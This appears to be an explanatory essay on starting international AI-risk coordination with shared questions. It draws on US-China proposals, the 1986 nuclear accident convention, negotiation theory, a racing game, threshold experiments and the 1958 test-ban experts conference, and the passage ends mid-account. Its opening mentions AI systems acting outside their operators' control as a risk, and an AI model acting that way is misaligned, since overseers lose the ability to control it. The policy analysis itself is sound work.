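# Starting with shared questions in international coordination on AI risk: the reasoning and the record

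## What does it mean to start with shared questions, and who proposes it for AI?

International coordination on AI risk means governments working together on harms from advanced AI that no country can keep out alone, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and systems that act outside their operators' control. Some proposals are answer-led, meaning they start with a specific rule, limit or prohibition for states to accept. In a question-led process, states first agree on what they need to find out, define or discuss, and leave the rules for later.

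In September 2026, just after the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for talking about AI incidents, Liu Chong proposed beginning with a common language of risk. Liu heads a research centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. The Korean journalist 최 summarised the proposal from the South China Morning Post in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. It was led by three questions: how much independent action by an AI system makes its autonomy dangerous, which behaviour by a model counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop a training run.

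Liu preferred these questions to red lines, the fixed limits that many other proposals ask for. In Liu's view, AI changes too quickly for any clear line between safe and unsafe to hold, so the two countries would do better with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. They could also share a vocabulary without copying each other's industrial policy or handing over core technology or model parameters, the learned numbers that make up an AI system. The minimum arrangements for handling risk would still stand if the rivalry continued or got worse. Liu expects trust to grow out of this. An essay on the website China-US Focus is less hopeful, arguing that strategic trust over AI is unrealistic under current conditions but that the two countries can seek a shared understanding of risk without it.

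These questions are still not neutral. Liu also called for tighter supervision of the leading AI companies, and for American firms to take the lead in disclosing risks because so many of the top American models are closed to outsiders. Asking when to stop training also comes close to proposing a rule about it. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, openly combined questions with such proposals. It wanted American and Chinese officials to share their worries about losing control of AI models and, in the same session, to start discussing how to "pace the frontier", meaning to moderate the speed of AI development.

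Still, the two governments need some of these definitions whatever their other aims. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Without an agreed threshold, neither government would know when to use the channel.

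### From a question to a rule

States move from a shared question to a working rule through several separate agreements, and they can stop at any of them. They may first agree on the question, and then on a finding, which is a statement of fact, or of how far experts disagree, that rivals accept as a basis for discussion. They may then agree on a principle about how states ought to behave, then on a binding rule, which is an obligation in international law, and finally on verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps its commitment. In the 1980s, governments went through most of these stages on a problem close to Liu's, which was when a country must tell its neighbours about a nuclear accident.

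The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear energy. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) date the question to June 1982, when experts meeting under the agency reported that an accident near a border could seriously harm the neighboring country, and that states needed to settle beforehand which events to report. Governments committed themselves to very little at this point, only letting another group study the matter.

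That group met in May 1984, with experts and observers from 19 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. It agreed that an event is reportable if radioactive material has crossed, or might cross, an international border and if the release "could be of radiological safety significance". This is more a definition than a discovery, but it served as an agreed finding because Soviet and American experts now had one description of what their governments might argue about. A state that accepts a finding takes on no duty to act, but it can't easily claim later that nobody knew what the term meant.

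Along with the definition, the experts set out a principle that if the emergency planning zone around a plant crossed a border, the authorities on the other side should be told of an emergency "forthwith". The word "should" made this a recommendation, and the IAEA offered the text only as guidance that neighbouring states might use in their own arrangements. A government that ignored such a principle would risk its reputation and little else.

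On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had helped draft the guidelines, but it took nearly three days to disclose the accident, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Negotiators then finished a treaty in four months. The text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), follows the experts' definition closely but uses the binding verb "shall". Fifty countries, including both superpowers, signed at once. When reporters asked what difference the treaty would have made in April, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation."

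The convention has no real verification and does not provide for inspectors to look for an accident that a government has kept quiet. States that disagree about how the convention applies must consult, and after a year any of them can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, except against a state that has opted out of those procedures. The nearest thing to an outside check is a provision for the IAEA to look into radiation monitoring for a country that has no nuclear activities but has a nuclear neighbour outside the convention. Otherwise, the country that had the accident is the first to judge whether the release might matter abroad. Under the convention, a government could still blame a delay on that judgement, as Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation, did after Chernobyl when he said that officials had failed to understand the scale of the accident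 or to realise that contamination would leave the country.

The early work on definitions probably helped speed up the negotiation, because the drafters already had agreed wording. But the guidelines had been in print for more than a year, and governments turned them into a treaty only after Chernobyl. The case suggests that work on shared questions can prepare a text for governments to use once they want a treaty, but it is poor evidence that such work creates the demand.

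### Talks between governments and between experts

Diplomats distinguish two kinds of talks by who takes part. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, published by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), takes its definitions from the institute's glossary. Track I means formal discussions, usually among high-level political and military leaders, about things like treaties and cease-fires. Track II means unofficial dialogue. Its participants, often academics and retired officials, can't commit a government to anything, but USIP says elsewhere that it gives them a private setting for conversations that officials cannot or will not hold.

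One Track II group has already tried something like Liu's exercise. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. At its twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, participants proposed 20 AI risk terms, and each side then wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The paired definitions are useful because they show where the experts differ, but they are not yet an agreed finding, and no government has accepted them.

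MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), a Georgetown University professor and a former American diplomat, argued for official talks that are just as modest. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, published a week before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, they called for a dialogue in which government technical experts would prepare a common understanding of AI's opportunities, harms and countermeasures but would not "negotiate specific outcomes". They were responding to Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software.

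One reason they gave was that experts in the two countries already agree in very general terms on the harmful uses of AI and on reasonable countermeasures, and that agreement could be made more precise. They also argued that each country is exposed to the other's failures. A cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would hit the world economy roughly as the COVID pandemic did, and one evaluation had found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models. They thought China might be ready to talk because a Chinese technical committee had published a realistic account of the weaknesses of Chinese models.

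By July the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue, and MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) proposes an even more modest goal for it. The two sides would exchange testing methods and safeguards for a short list of risks, and neither would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. They might eventually discuss red lines, after trust slowly recovers, but the paper says they should not aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms". Its model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader's policy depended on the other's, so they only had to negotiate when and where to make the statement.

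In the sequence from question to rule, that statement is a principle, and MacCarthy and Schonander would be content for the talks to stop there or earlier. Liu's definitions are also meant to establish when both countries should respond, so a dialogue that yields no rule in ten years has failed by Liu's standard, though perhaps not by theirs. The Cold War precedent that MacCarthy and Schonander cite is an awkward fit for their proposal. American and Soviet specialists worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and missile data to check compliance with arms control limits, the sort of agreement the pair want to exclude from the talks.

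Much of what talks can achieve depends on three pieces of procedure: the mandate, the consensus rule and the chair's summary. A mandate is the written instruction that says what a process may discuss, by when, and whether it may negotiate a text. Under a consensus rule, a meeting adopts nothing to which any participating state objects. The 94 delegations in Vienna adopted the accident convention by consensus, and they put off a Dutch proposal for states to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". A chair's summary avoids the need for consensus because the chair writes the record of the meeting and participants need not accept it line by line. For the same reason, it proves little about what any one state has accepted.

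Governments also compete over which questions to discuss. A CISS commentary on the renewed American-Chinese dialogue complained that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the items.

### Scientific assessments and citizens' assemblies

A scientific assessment is an organised review of existing evidence by many experts, written for governments. It is meant to be relevant to policy without recommending any. The best-known producer is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists write a long report from the published literature, and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary line by line. The cycle takes five to seven years. The UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation uses a lighter process. Governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve the text.

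Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, proposed two such reports for AI. Their paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024, when the UN was still negotiating over the scientific panel on AI that it has since created. Pouget and colleagues thought no single process would be enough. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but their involvement slows the work and can dilute it, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Much of the newest data on AI is also held by companies and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal. They therefore recommended that the UN run a broad, slow report with its member states deeply involved, and that independent scientists write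 a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year.

The design rests on a claim about history. Pouget and colleagues call a shared scientific picture "an important first step toward collective action" and say it was necessary for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, though it did not guarantee cooperation. Calling it necessary is a strong claim, and a list of successes that followed scientific assessments cannot show that states would have failed without them. Testing the claim would require looking at rules that states adopted while the science was still in dispute.

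Citizen deliberation puts the questions to members of the public rather than diplomats or specialists. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery to reflect a population, and the members hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Their recommendations can show what an informed public might accept, but the members do not represent any state, so the recommendations bind a government only if it chooses to adopt them.

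Others want to start with rules. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks to aim at agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Some campaigners go further and ask for a treaty that bans the most dangerous work.

### Four tests and a biased sample

Since nearly any meeting can claim to have improved understanding, the record of question-led processes needs harder tests, and four of them apply to every case:

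- Did the process produce an agreed finding?
- Did any party change its position?
- Did states adopt a rule?
- Did they keep it?

A process can pass one of these tests and fail the next. The nuclear accident talks produced a finding by 1984 and a rule in 1986. The Soviet Union had not followed the earlier guidance but signed the 1986 obligation, which counts as a changed position, though Chernobyl explains the change better than the expert meetings do. It is harder to establish whether states have kept the rule, because the convention doesn't assign anyone to search for unreported accidents. In general, showing that talks changed a government's position requires a record of what it held before and after, and some reason to credit the talks with the difference.

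The cases are skewed toward success. Talks that end in a treaty leave archives, memoirs and official histories, while talks that fade away often leave a few communiqués, and advocates tend to cite the ones that worked. For example, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished, cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, all fields where states did build something. It argues that states nearly always start with narrow, practical steps and build from there, and on that basis proposes a standard definition of a critical AI incident and a reporting window of about 72 hours. A list of famous cases can't provide a success rate, but studying the cases closely can still show how a question became a rule, what else had to happen first, and at which step other talks stopped.

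## Why might rivals agree on a question when they cannot agree on an answer?

Two governments can want the same question answered for opposite reasons. One may expect the evidence to support rapid development of a technology, while the other expects it to justify a halt. Agreeing to a study requires little of either government, which explains why states set up studies but not why a study would bring them closer to a rule. Scholars of international relations, law and negotiation have offered several explanations. These depend on different conditions, and rivals over AI meet only some of them.

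### Experts who change what states want

Haas (1992) argued in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert advice, that some problems are so technical that officials can't tell which policy would serve their state's interests. Much writing on international politics assumes instead that states know their interests and bargain for them. In Haas's account, officials facing such problems turn to specialists, whose explanation of causes and effects may lead them to revise an interest or notice one they had missed. If specialists in several countries give the same explanation, their governments may end up with compatible policies without any of them having won a negotiation.

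Haas calls such a network an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. The shared standards are probably the most useful part for rivals. Haas expects members to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermines their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over the ozone layer, for example, company scientists stood by their findings even though these conflicted with their employers' immediate economic needs.

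The experts don't have to agree on everything. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited an American community with a key role in creating a shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. Adler described that community as factions that had found common ground against other thinkers and policies.

Haas set limits on the theory. Officials often don't recognize how little they understand an issue until a crisis forces them to, which fits Chernobyl's role in the nuclear accident convention. Experts' influence also depends on which states hold power. A study of economic planning after the Second World War, published in the same issue, suggested that experts could agree only in areas away from the political fight. Haas also cited earlier research that found governments guarded their autonomy over technical matters as closely as over security, and became less willing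 to coordinate as they noticed the political drawbacks.

Another limit, more important for AI, is that Haas means uncertainty about how the world works, such as what a chemical does in the upper atmosphere, and explicitly excludes guesses about other states' intentions. Much of what Washington and Beijing don't know about each other's AI programmes concerns intentions. Scientists might tell both governments how a model behaves in tests, but not whether the other government will keep its word.

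The evidence for the theory is also narrower than its fame suggests. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) found that most research had studied only groups of scientists, one case at a time. Such studies can show how experts influenced a decision, but not how often they do so.

### Persuasion, and not knowing who will gain

Haas explains where a government might get a new belief. For two rivals to reach the same belief, one usually has to be persuaded. In ordinary bargaining, each side keeps its goals fixed and tries to move the other with offers and threats. Risse (2000), in *Let's Argue!*, drew attention to a different activity, in which the parties test each other's claims, including claims about what their interests are, and are open to changing their minds. Scholars already recognised two kinds of behaviour, calculating one's advantage and following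 accepted norms, and Risse added arguing as a third.

Suppose American officials say that a certain test detects dangerous autonomy in an AI model. A Chinese delegate who is bargaining might offer to accept the test in return for looser export controls. A delegate who is arguing would say that the test misses some dangerous models, and the Americans would then have to defend or improve it. Talks limited to questions should leave more room for argument, because the delegates do not yet have a concession to protect.

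A delegate can also give reasons for a position that will never change, and from outside this looks much like honest argument. A government that changed its position without getting anything in return would be better evidence of persuasion. Risse's later *Global Governance and Communicative Action* (2004) also makes modest claims, describing arguing as a tool of "soft steering" that might make international decisions more legitimate and better at solving problems.

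Not knowing who will gain from a rule can also help negotiators agree on it. Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, asks why states manage to build institutions for some cross-border problems but not for similar ones. Part of Young's answer is that negotiators often can't tell how a general, long-lasting rule will affect their own country, which Young calls a veil of uncertainty. John Rawls had imagined people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in society. Young's negotiators know which state they represent but not whether it will gain or lose, so they have a selfish reason to want a procedure that is fair either way. The duty to report nuclear accidents is an example, since a country with reactors could be the source of the next radioactive cloud or lie downwind of it.

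For AI, this suggests that governments would find it easier to agree on how to define and investigate an incident before they know whose companies will have the most incidents to report. But research can also remove that uncertainty. According to Haas, one service experts provide is telling decision-makers who would win and who would lose, and a government that learns it would lose has less reason to accept a fair procedure. Young's argument is therefore a reason to fix at least the procedural rules before the findings come in. It also has little force for a government that is already sure its companies will stay ahead.

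### Agreement without shared reasons

People in a legal dispute can agree on how a case should come out and still disagree about why. A judge who thinks punishment should deter crime and one who thinks it should match the offender's guilt may settle on the same sentence. Sunstein (1995) argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that much of law works like this. The parties give relatively narrow reasons for a result, and when they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. In the lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein extended the idea to democratic discussion and other parts of social life.

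Sometimes people can agree only on an abstract principle. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein distinguished agreements on formulas such as freedom of speech, which help people write a constitution, from agreements on particular practices, which help them live under it. In AI diplomacy, the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control over nuclear weapons is a broad formula, while a 72-hour window for reporting AI incidents would be a practice.

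In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. They considered two groups of researchers, one worried mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and the other about much more capable future systems. They thought that people may have overstated the division, and that even if it was real, the groups could cooperate on selected policies without resolving it. But both groups want responsible AI policy, and rival states don't start with that much in common.

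Sunstein's argument gives less support to question-led processes than it first seems to. The parties in his cases agree on an outcome and leave the theory open. Applied strictly, the argument supports a small answer-led proposal, like the 72-hour window, at least as much as a list of questions. It supports question-led talks only through the weaker idea that governments don't need the same motive for investigating something.

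Mediators use a method called joint fact-finding to address a familiar problem in technical disputes, where each party collects the data that suit its position and discounts the rest. As MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* describes it, the parties choose the critical technical questions together, work out how to answer them, commission studies from experts they all trust, and then receive and judge the results together. Consensus Building Institute (2007), in a set of training slides, adds that the parties should agree on what they know, don't know and need to know. It also lists several ways to divide the work. Citizens can frame the questions and leave the research to experts, the parties can appoint an independent fact-finder, or they can do the research jointly.

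A party that helps choose the method and the experts before the results are known will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. This is an advantage over the usual exchange of rival reports. But mediators work mostly with people who live under one government, where a court or regulator may be able to compel a company to release its data. Two rival states have no such authority above them, and each can withhold the evidence that matters most.

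### When does a shared fact change the outcome?

Even if the experts are honest and both governments believe them, agreement on the facts may not be enough. In a simple game that illustrates this, two states each decide whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. If at least one races, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that lowers both states' payoffs by 10. The table gives the average payoffs, with the expected loss of 10 × *p* subtracted where it applies.

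| What the states do | Danger ignored | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −3 |
| Both race | 1 each | 0.5 each | −2 each |

Leaving the danger aside, a state always gets one point less by restraining than by racing. It gets 3 instead of 4 if the other state restrains, and 0 instead of 1 if the other races. Removing the danger is worth 10 × *p*, but both states must restrain to remove it. So if the other state restrains, restraint is better only if *p* is above 0.1. If the other races, the danger remains either way, so racing is always better.

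Now suppose the two states disagree about the danger. State A thinks *p* is 0.05 and State B thinks it is 0.3. A estimates that racing against a restrained rival brings 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so A will race whatever B does. B would restrain if A did. But B can see that A will race, and B estimates that restraint would then bring −3 and racing −2. B therefore races too, although both states would have preferred mutual restraint.

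If a joint study convinces both states that *p* is 0.3, mutual restraint becomes stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. A state that breaks away to race now drops from 3 to 1. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that stops while the other continues falls from −2 to −3. The finding therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, and the states still have to convince each other that they will hold back.

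A higher *p* does at least reduce how sure each state must be that its rival will show restraint. Restraint loses a state one point for certain and saves it 10 × *p* points only if the other state also shows restraint, so it is worth choosing when *p* multiplied by the chance of the other's restraint is more than 0.1. A state must therefore be more than two-thirds sure of its rival if *p* is 0.15, but only more than one-third sure if *p* is 0.3.

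A joint study could also convince both states that *p* is 0.05. Each then does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.5 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing on the facts does not help here, because the fact they agree on gives each state a reason to race. An enforced rule could make mutual restraint stable again if it penalized a state that races alone by more than half a point. Proposals that start with rules therefore have the better argument in this version of the game.

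In this simplified game, the states choose once, simultaneously, and can't slow down partly. They know each other's beliefs, they have the same payoffs, and the danger is equally likely whether one or both of them race. Real governments can watch each other and respond over many years, and the prospect of retaliation can keep them from racing even when *p* is low. The payoffs are invented, so the 0.1 figure applies only to this example.

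The boldest simplification may be to assume that governments have a single value for *p*. Haas cites the social theorist Jon Elster's view that decision-makers can usually list the possible outcomes but not put probabilities on them. Experts may also agree only on a range. If they report that *p* lies between 0.05 and 0.3, a government that wants to race can plan on the low figure and race as it would have without the study.

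### Experiments with a hidden danger point

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a related idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played for real money in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The chips stood for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but the players didn't know that. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a personal amount, neither of which was binding.

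When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it, and in each of the other two a single player had broken a pledge. When the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. Barrett and Dannenberg then made the threshold uncertain. The players knew only that a computerised spinning wheel would pick it after they had bought their chips, with every value between 100 and 200 equally likely. All ten groups fell short, as did another ten that knew neither the threshold nor the loss.

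The players kept talking about cooperation when the threshold was hidden. They proposed higher targets than when it was known, an average of 166 chips against 152, but bought only about 77. With a known threshold, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while 82 per cent bought fewer when it was hidden.

The collapse follows from what each player stands to gain. If the threshold is exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135, the last player can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more €1 chip cuts the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player, and the chip pays another €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The player therefore keeps the euro and hopes that others will spend theirs.

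The same calculation shows how much the uncertainty would have to shrink. A €1 chip is worth €1.55 to its buyer if the range is 10 chips wide, but only €0.80 if it is 20 chips wide. The break-even width is about 15.8 chips, so in theory cooperation should hold below that width and fail above it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

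| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 condition, the remaining six groups had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. The results for the exact threshold and the widest range match those from 2012, so the two papers probably share those groups and are not fully independent tests. Even so, the results drop sharply between the second and third rows. Cutting the range from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, although it made the players' pledges more honest.

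The experiment favoured early warnings, because its players faced the same threshold range from start to finish. In real life a warning arrives after people have got used to not cooperating. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six. Over ten rounds they paid into a common account, knowing that they would each lose 90 per cent of their remaining money if the total fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, the experimenters unexpectedly narrowed this range to $84–$156 for some groups and to $108–$132 for others. Only the $108–$132 range increased cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent the loss.

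If any of this applies to governments, their choice of questions matters a good deal. Knowing where the danger began made a very large difference to the students, while better estimates of how bad a disaster would be made no significant difference. Among Liu Chong's three questions for American-Chinese talks, the one about when a developer should slow or stop a training run comes closest to asking where the danger begins. It may also be the hardest to answer. The experimenters told the students where the threshold was, but no one can give governments the same assurance about AI, which may not have a single danger point.

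Barrett expects the same difficulty with climate, and told Climate Central that uncertainty about abrupt and catastrophic change can never fall close to zero. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend changing the incentives directly. Governments can restrict trade with countries that stay outside a treaty, as they did to protect the ozone layer, or adopt technical standards that become more valuable to each country as others join, as they did to limit oil releases from tankers. Neither rule requires anyone to find the danger point first. Still, Hurlstone and colleagues report from the earlier literature that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing none, so agreeing that a danger point exists may help governments a little.

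### Disputes that more science can't settle

All of this assumes that research narrows disagreement. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argued that research often widens disagreement in political disputes. Nature is so complicated that competent scientists can assemble true facts to support quite different policies, which Sarewitz calls an "excess of objectivity". More research then gives every side more facts to choose from.

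One of Sarewitz's examples is a plan to measure ocean warming by sending sound long distances through the water. Biologists feared that the noise would harm whales. The US National Research Council studied the matter and could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as proof that they had been right to object. The two groups cared about different things, and the report could not settle which mattered more. Sarewitz doesn't accuse either group of bad science.

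Uncertainty can grow as more people study a question. For years, scientists working for the US Department of Energy estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year seeped through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site of a nuclear waste store. Outside reviewers pushed the department to dig a tunnel, where researchers found traces of atmospheric bomb tests, a sign that water had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the likely range at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. The first estimate had looked firm partly because the work was sponsored by a single agency with an interest in building the store.

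Governments trust an international assessment more when its panel includes their own experts, but by Sarewitz's account a more varied panel will often report a wider range. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, a slightly wider range was enough to end cooperation. Surely the new range at Yucca Mountain was nearer the truth and false precision is a poor basis for a treaty, but that doesn't make a treaty any easier to get.

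Sarewitz's remedy is to settle the values first, through politics, and then ask science how to reach the goals. The model is the 2000 American presidential election, which came down to 537 votes in Florida. Experts might have argued for years about the true count. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result because they accepted the procedure. Sarewitz also suggests, half playfully, a "quiet period" in gridlocked disputes, during which anyone making a scientific claim in public debate would also have to state their values and interests.

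The game can illustrate Sarewitz's worry. Suppose one state cares much more than the other about winning, and values racing alone at 8 instead of 4. Restraint now suits it only if the danger, *p*, is above 0.5. Both states can sincerely agree that *p* is 0.3, and this one will still race. The scientists will have settled the factual question, but the states will still disagree about how much winning is worth.

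But Sarewitz's remedy depends on an authority that rivals usually lack. Florida had courts that both candidates would obey, while no court has that authority over the United States and China. If they had to settle their values before studying anything, they might never start. Sarewitz's argument is also weaker when rivals already want to avoid the same outcome. Neither government wants terrorists to get help with a biological weapon, so they have less to fight over in a finding about which safeguards work than in one about the military value of AI.

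Sarewitz also accepts that research can bring a problem to public attention and help once people have chosen a goal, but denies that it can choose the goal for them. A question-led process can account for this if its questions include what each government is trying to protect. If it sticks to technical questions, it may only make the argument about values harder to see.

### Who chooses the questions?

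Deciding what to study already favours some answers. Haas recognised this, and quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". According to Haas, experts on trade in services, nuclear arms, whaling and the ozone layer framed each issue before the negotiations, which helped bring about the outcomes they preferred and exclude others.

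Trade in genetically modified food shows how the choice of question can favour one side. Under World Trade Organization rules, as Sarewitz describes them, a country may restrict this trade only on the basis of a scientific assessment of risk. In many European countries, most people told pollsters that they wouldn't buy such food even if it were safe, better for the environment and cheaper. They worried about secretive decisions, the motives of multinational companies and the future of European farming. A process that considers only risk excludes those objections, so it favours open trade before anyone has looked at the evidence. The choice of question also decides who may take part, because scientific debates are often restricted to people with credentials, as *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* points out in Issues in Science and Technology.

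The same can happen with AI. If two governments ask only which model behaviour counts as an incident, they leave out whether a few companies should be building such models at all. A question about when to stop a training run would put most of the burden on whoever trains the largest models. A government that expects to fall behind might want to start with access to chips, while one that is ahead might prefer to start with any other question.

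Joint fact-finding partly addresses the problem of biased questions, since each party can insist on its own questions before the research begins. Under a consensus rule, a state can also veto an agenda it thinks is rigged. But it can use the same veto to block a fair question whose answer it would rather not hear, which may leave only questions that threaten nobody. Proposals that start with an answer have a similar problem. A treaty that caps the size of training runs rests on a view of where the danger lies, and governments would be voting on that view without having discussed it separately.

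## What did joint scientific work contribute to limits on nuclear testing?

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on whether to ban nuclear tests, so they asked scientists from both blocs whether anyone could police a ban. Fear of fallout had pushed them to talk. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man, and many doctors and biologists warned of genetic damage around the world. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) says the governments disagreed mainly about whether to stop testing or set up controls first. The Soviets wanted to stop testing first because they expected inspectors to spy, while the Americans wanted controls first because they thought a closed society could test in secret.

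The two governments didn't agree on what the study was for. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first refused a meeting of experts, saying that a test ban was a political matter. President Eisenhower replied that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow and the experts would handle the formalities, while the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. Khrushchev accepted in May, and the ambiguity may well have helped.

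### The Geneva system

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva for seven weeks from 1 July 1958. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an insider's account by Scoville that the CIA later declassified, describes two days of manoeuvring at the start. The Soviets wanted the West to promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded, and the Western delegates refused. The Soviets then asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and gave way.

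After that the delegates mostly talked about science, and some of them changed their minds. The Soviets had presented theoretical figures for how far away a listening post could detect the sound of an explosion. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and showed that the true distances were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western text with small changes. This exchange came close to Risse's idea of arguing.

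After several weeks, the Soviets made a real concession by accepting flights over national territory to collect radioactive debris, with each country using its own aircraft but carrying foreign observers. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts that three years earlier, Moscow had taken two weeks to reject Eisenhower's plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to fly over each other's territory.

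Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because they send out seismic waves as earthquakes do and the experts had records from only one contained underground nuclear test. That test, the American Rainier shot of September 1957, had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so every distant station should record an upward movement first, while an earthquake should produce a downward one at some stations. The Western experts wanted a clear first movement at five stations for each event, and the number of stations needed worldwide depended largely on this requirement.

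For explosions of one kiloton, the Western calculation came to about 650 stations. The Soviets had offered 100 or so. The delegates got out of this by raising the yield to five kilotons, and they settled on a plan from William Penney, the head of the British delegation:

- 160 to 170 control posts on land, 60 of them on islands, and about ten ships
- roughly 30 specialists at each post, with 15 to 20 posts inside the Soviet Union
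- correct identification of 90 per cent of seismic events equivalent to five kilotons or more

The rest, between 20 and 100 events a year, would need an on-site inspection. The Soviets agreed to inspection in principle, but the conference didn't settle who could order one. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with each member able to veto.

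Many of the American delegates arrived believing that the Soviets meant to test in secret while the West stopped. By the end, every Western representative whom Scoville asked had dropped that idea. The Soviets had pressed for a system that could detect explosions as small as one kiloton, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. Scoville expected that Moscow would openly end a testing halt rather than risk being caught breaking it.

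### How the finding came apart

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year once they did. All three nuclear powers tested heavily in the two months before then. Results from Hardtack II, one of the American test series in this period, contradicted the experts' figures.

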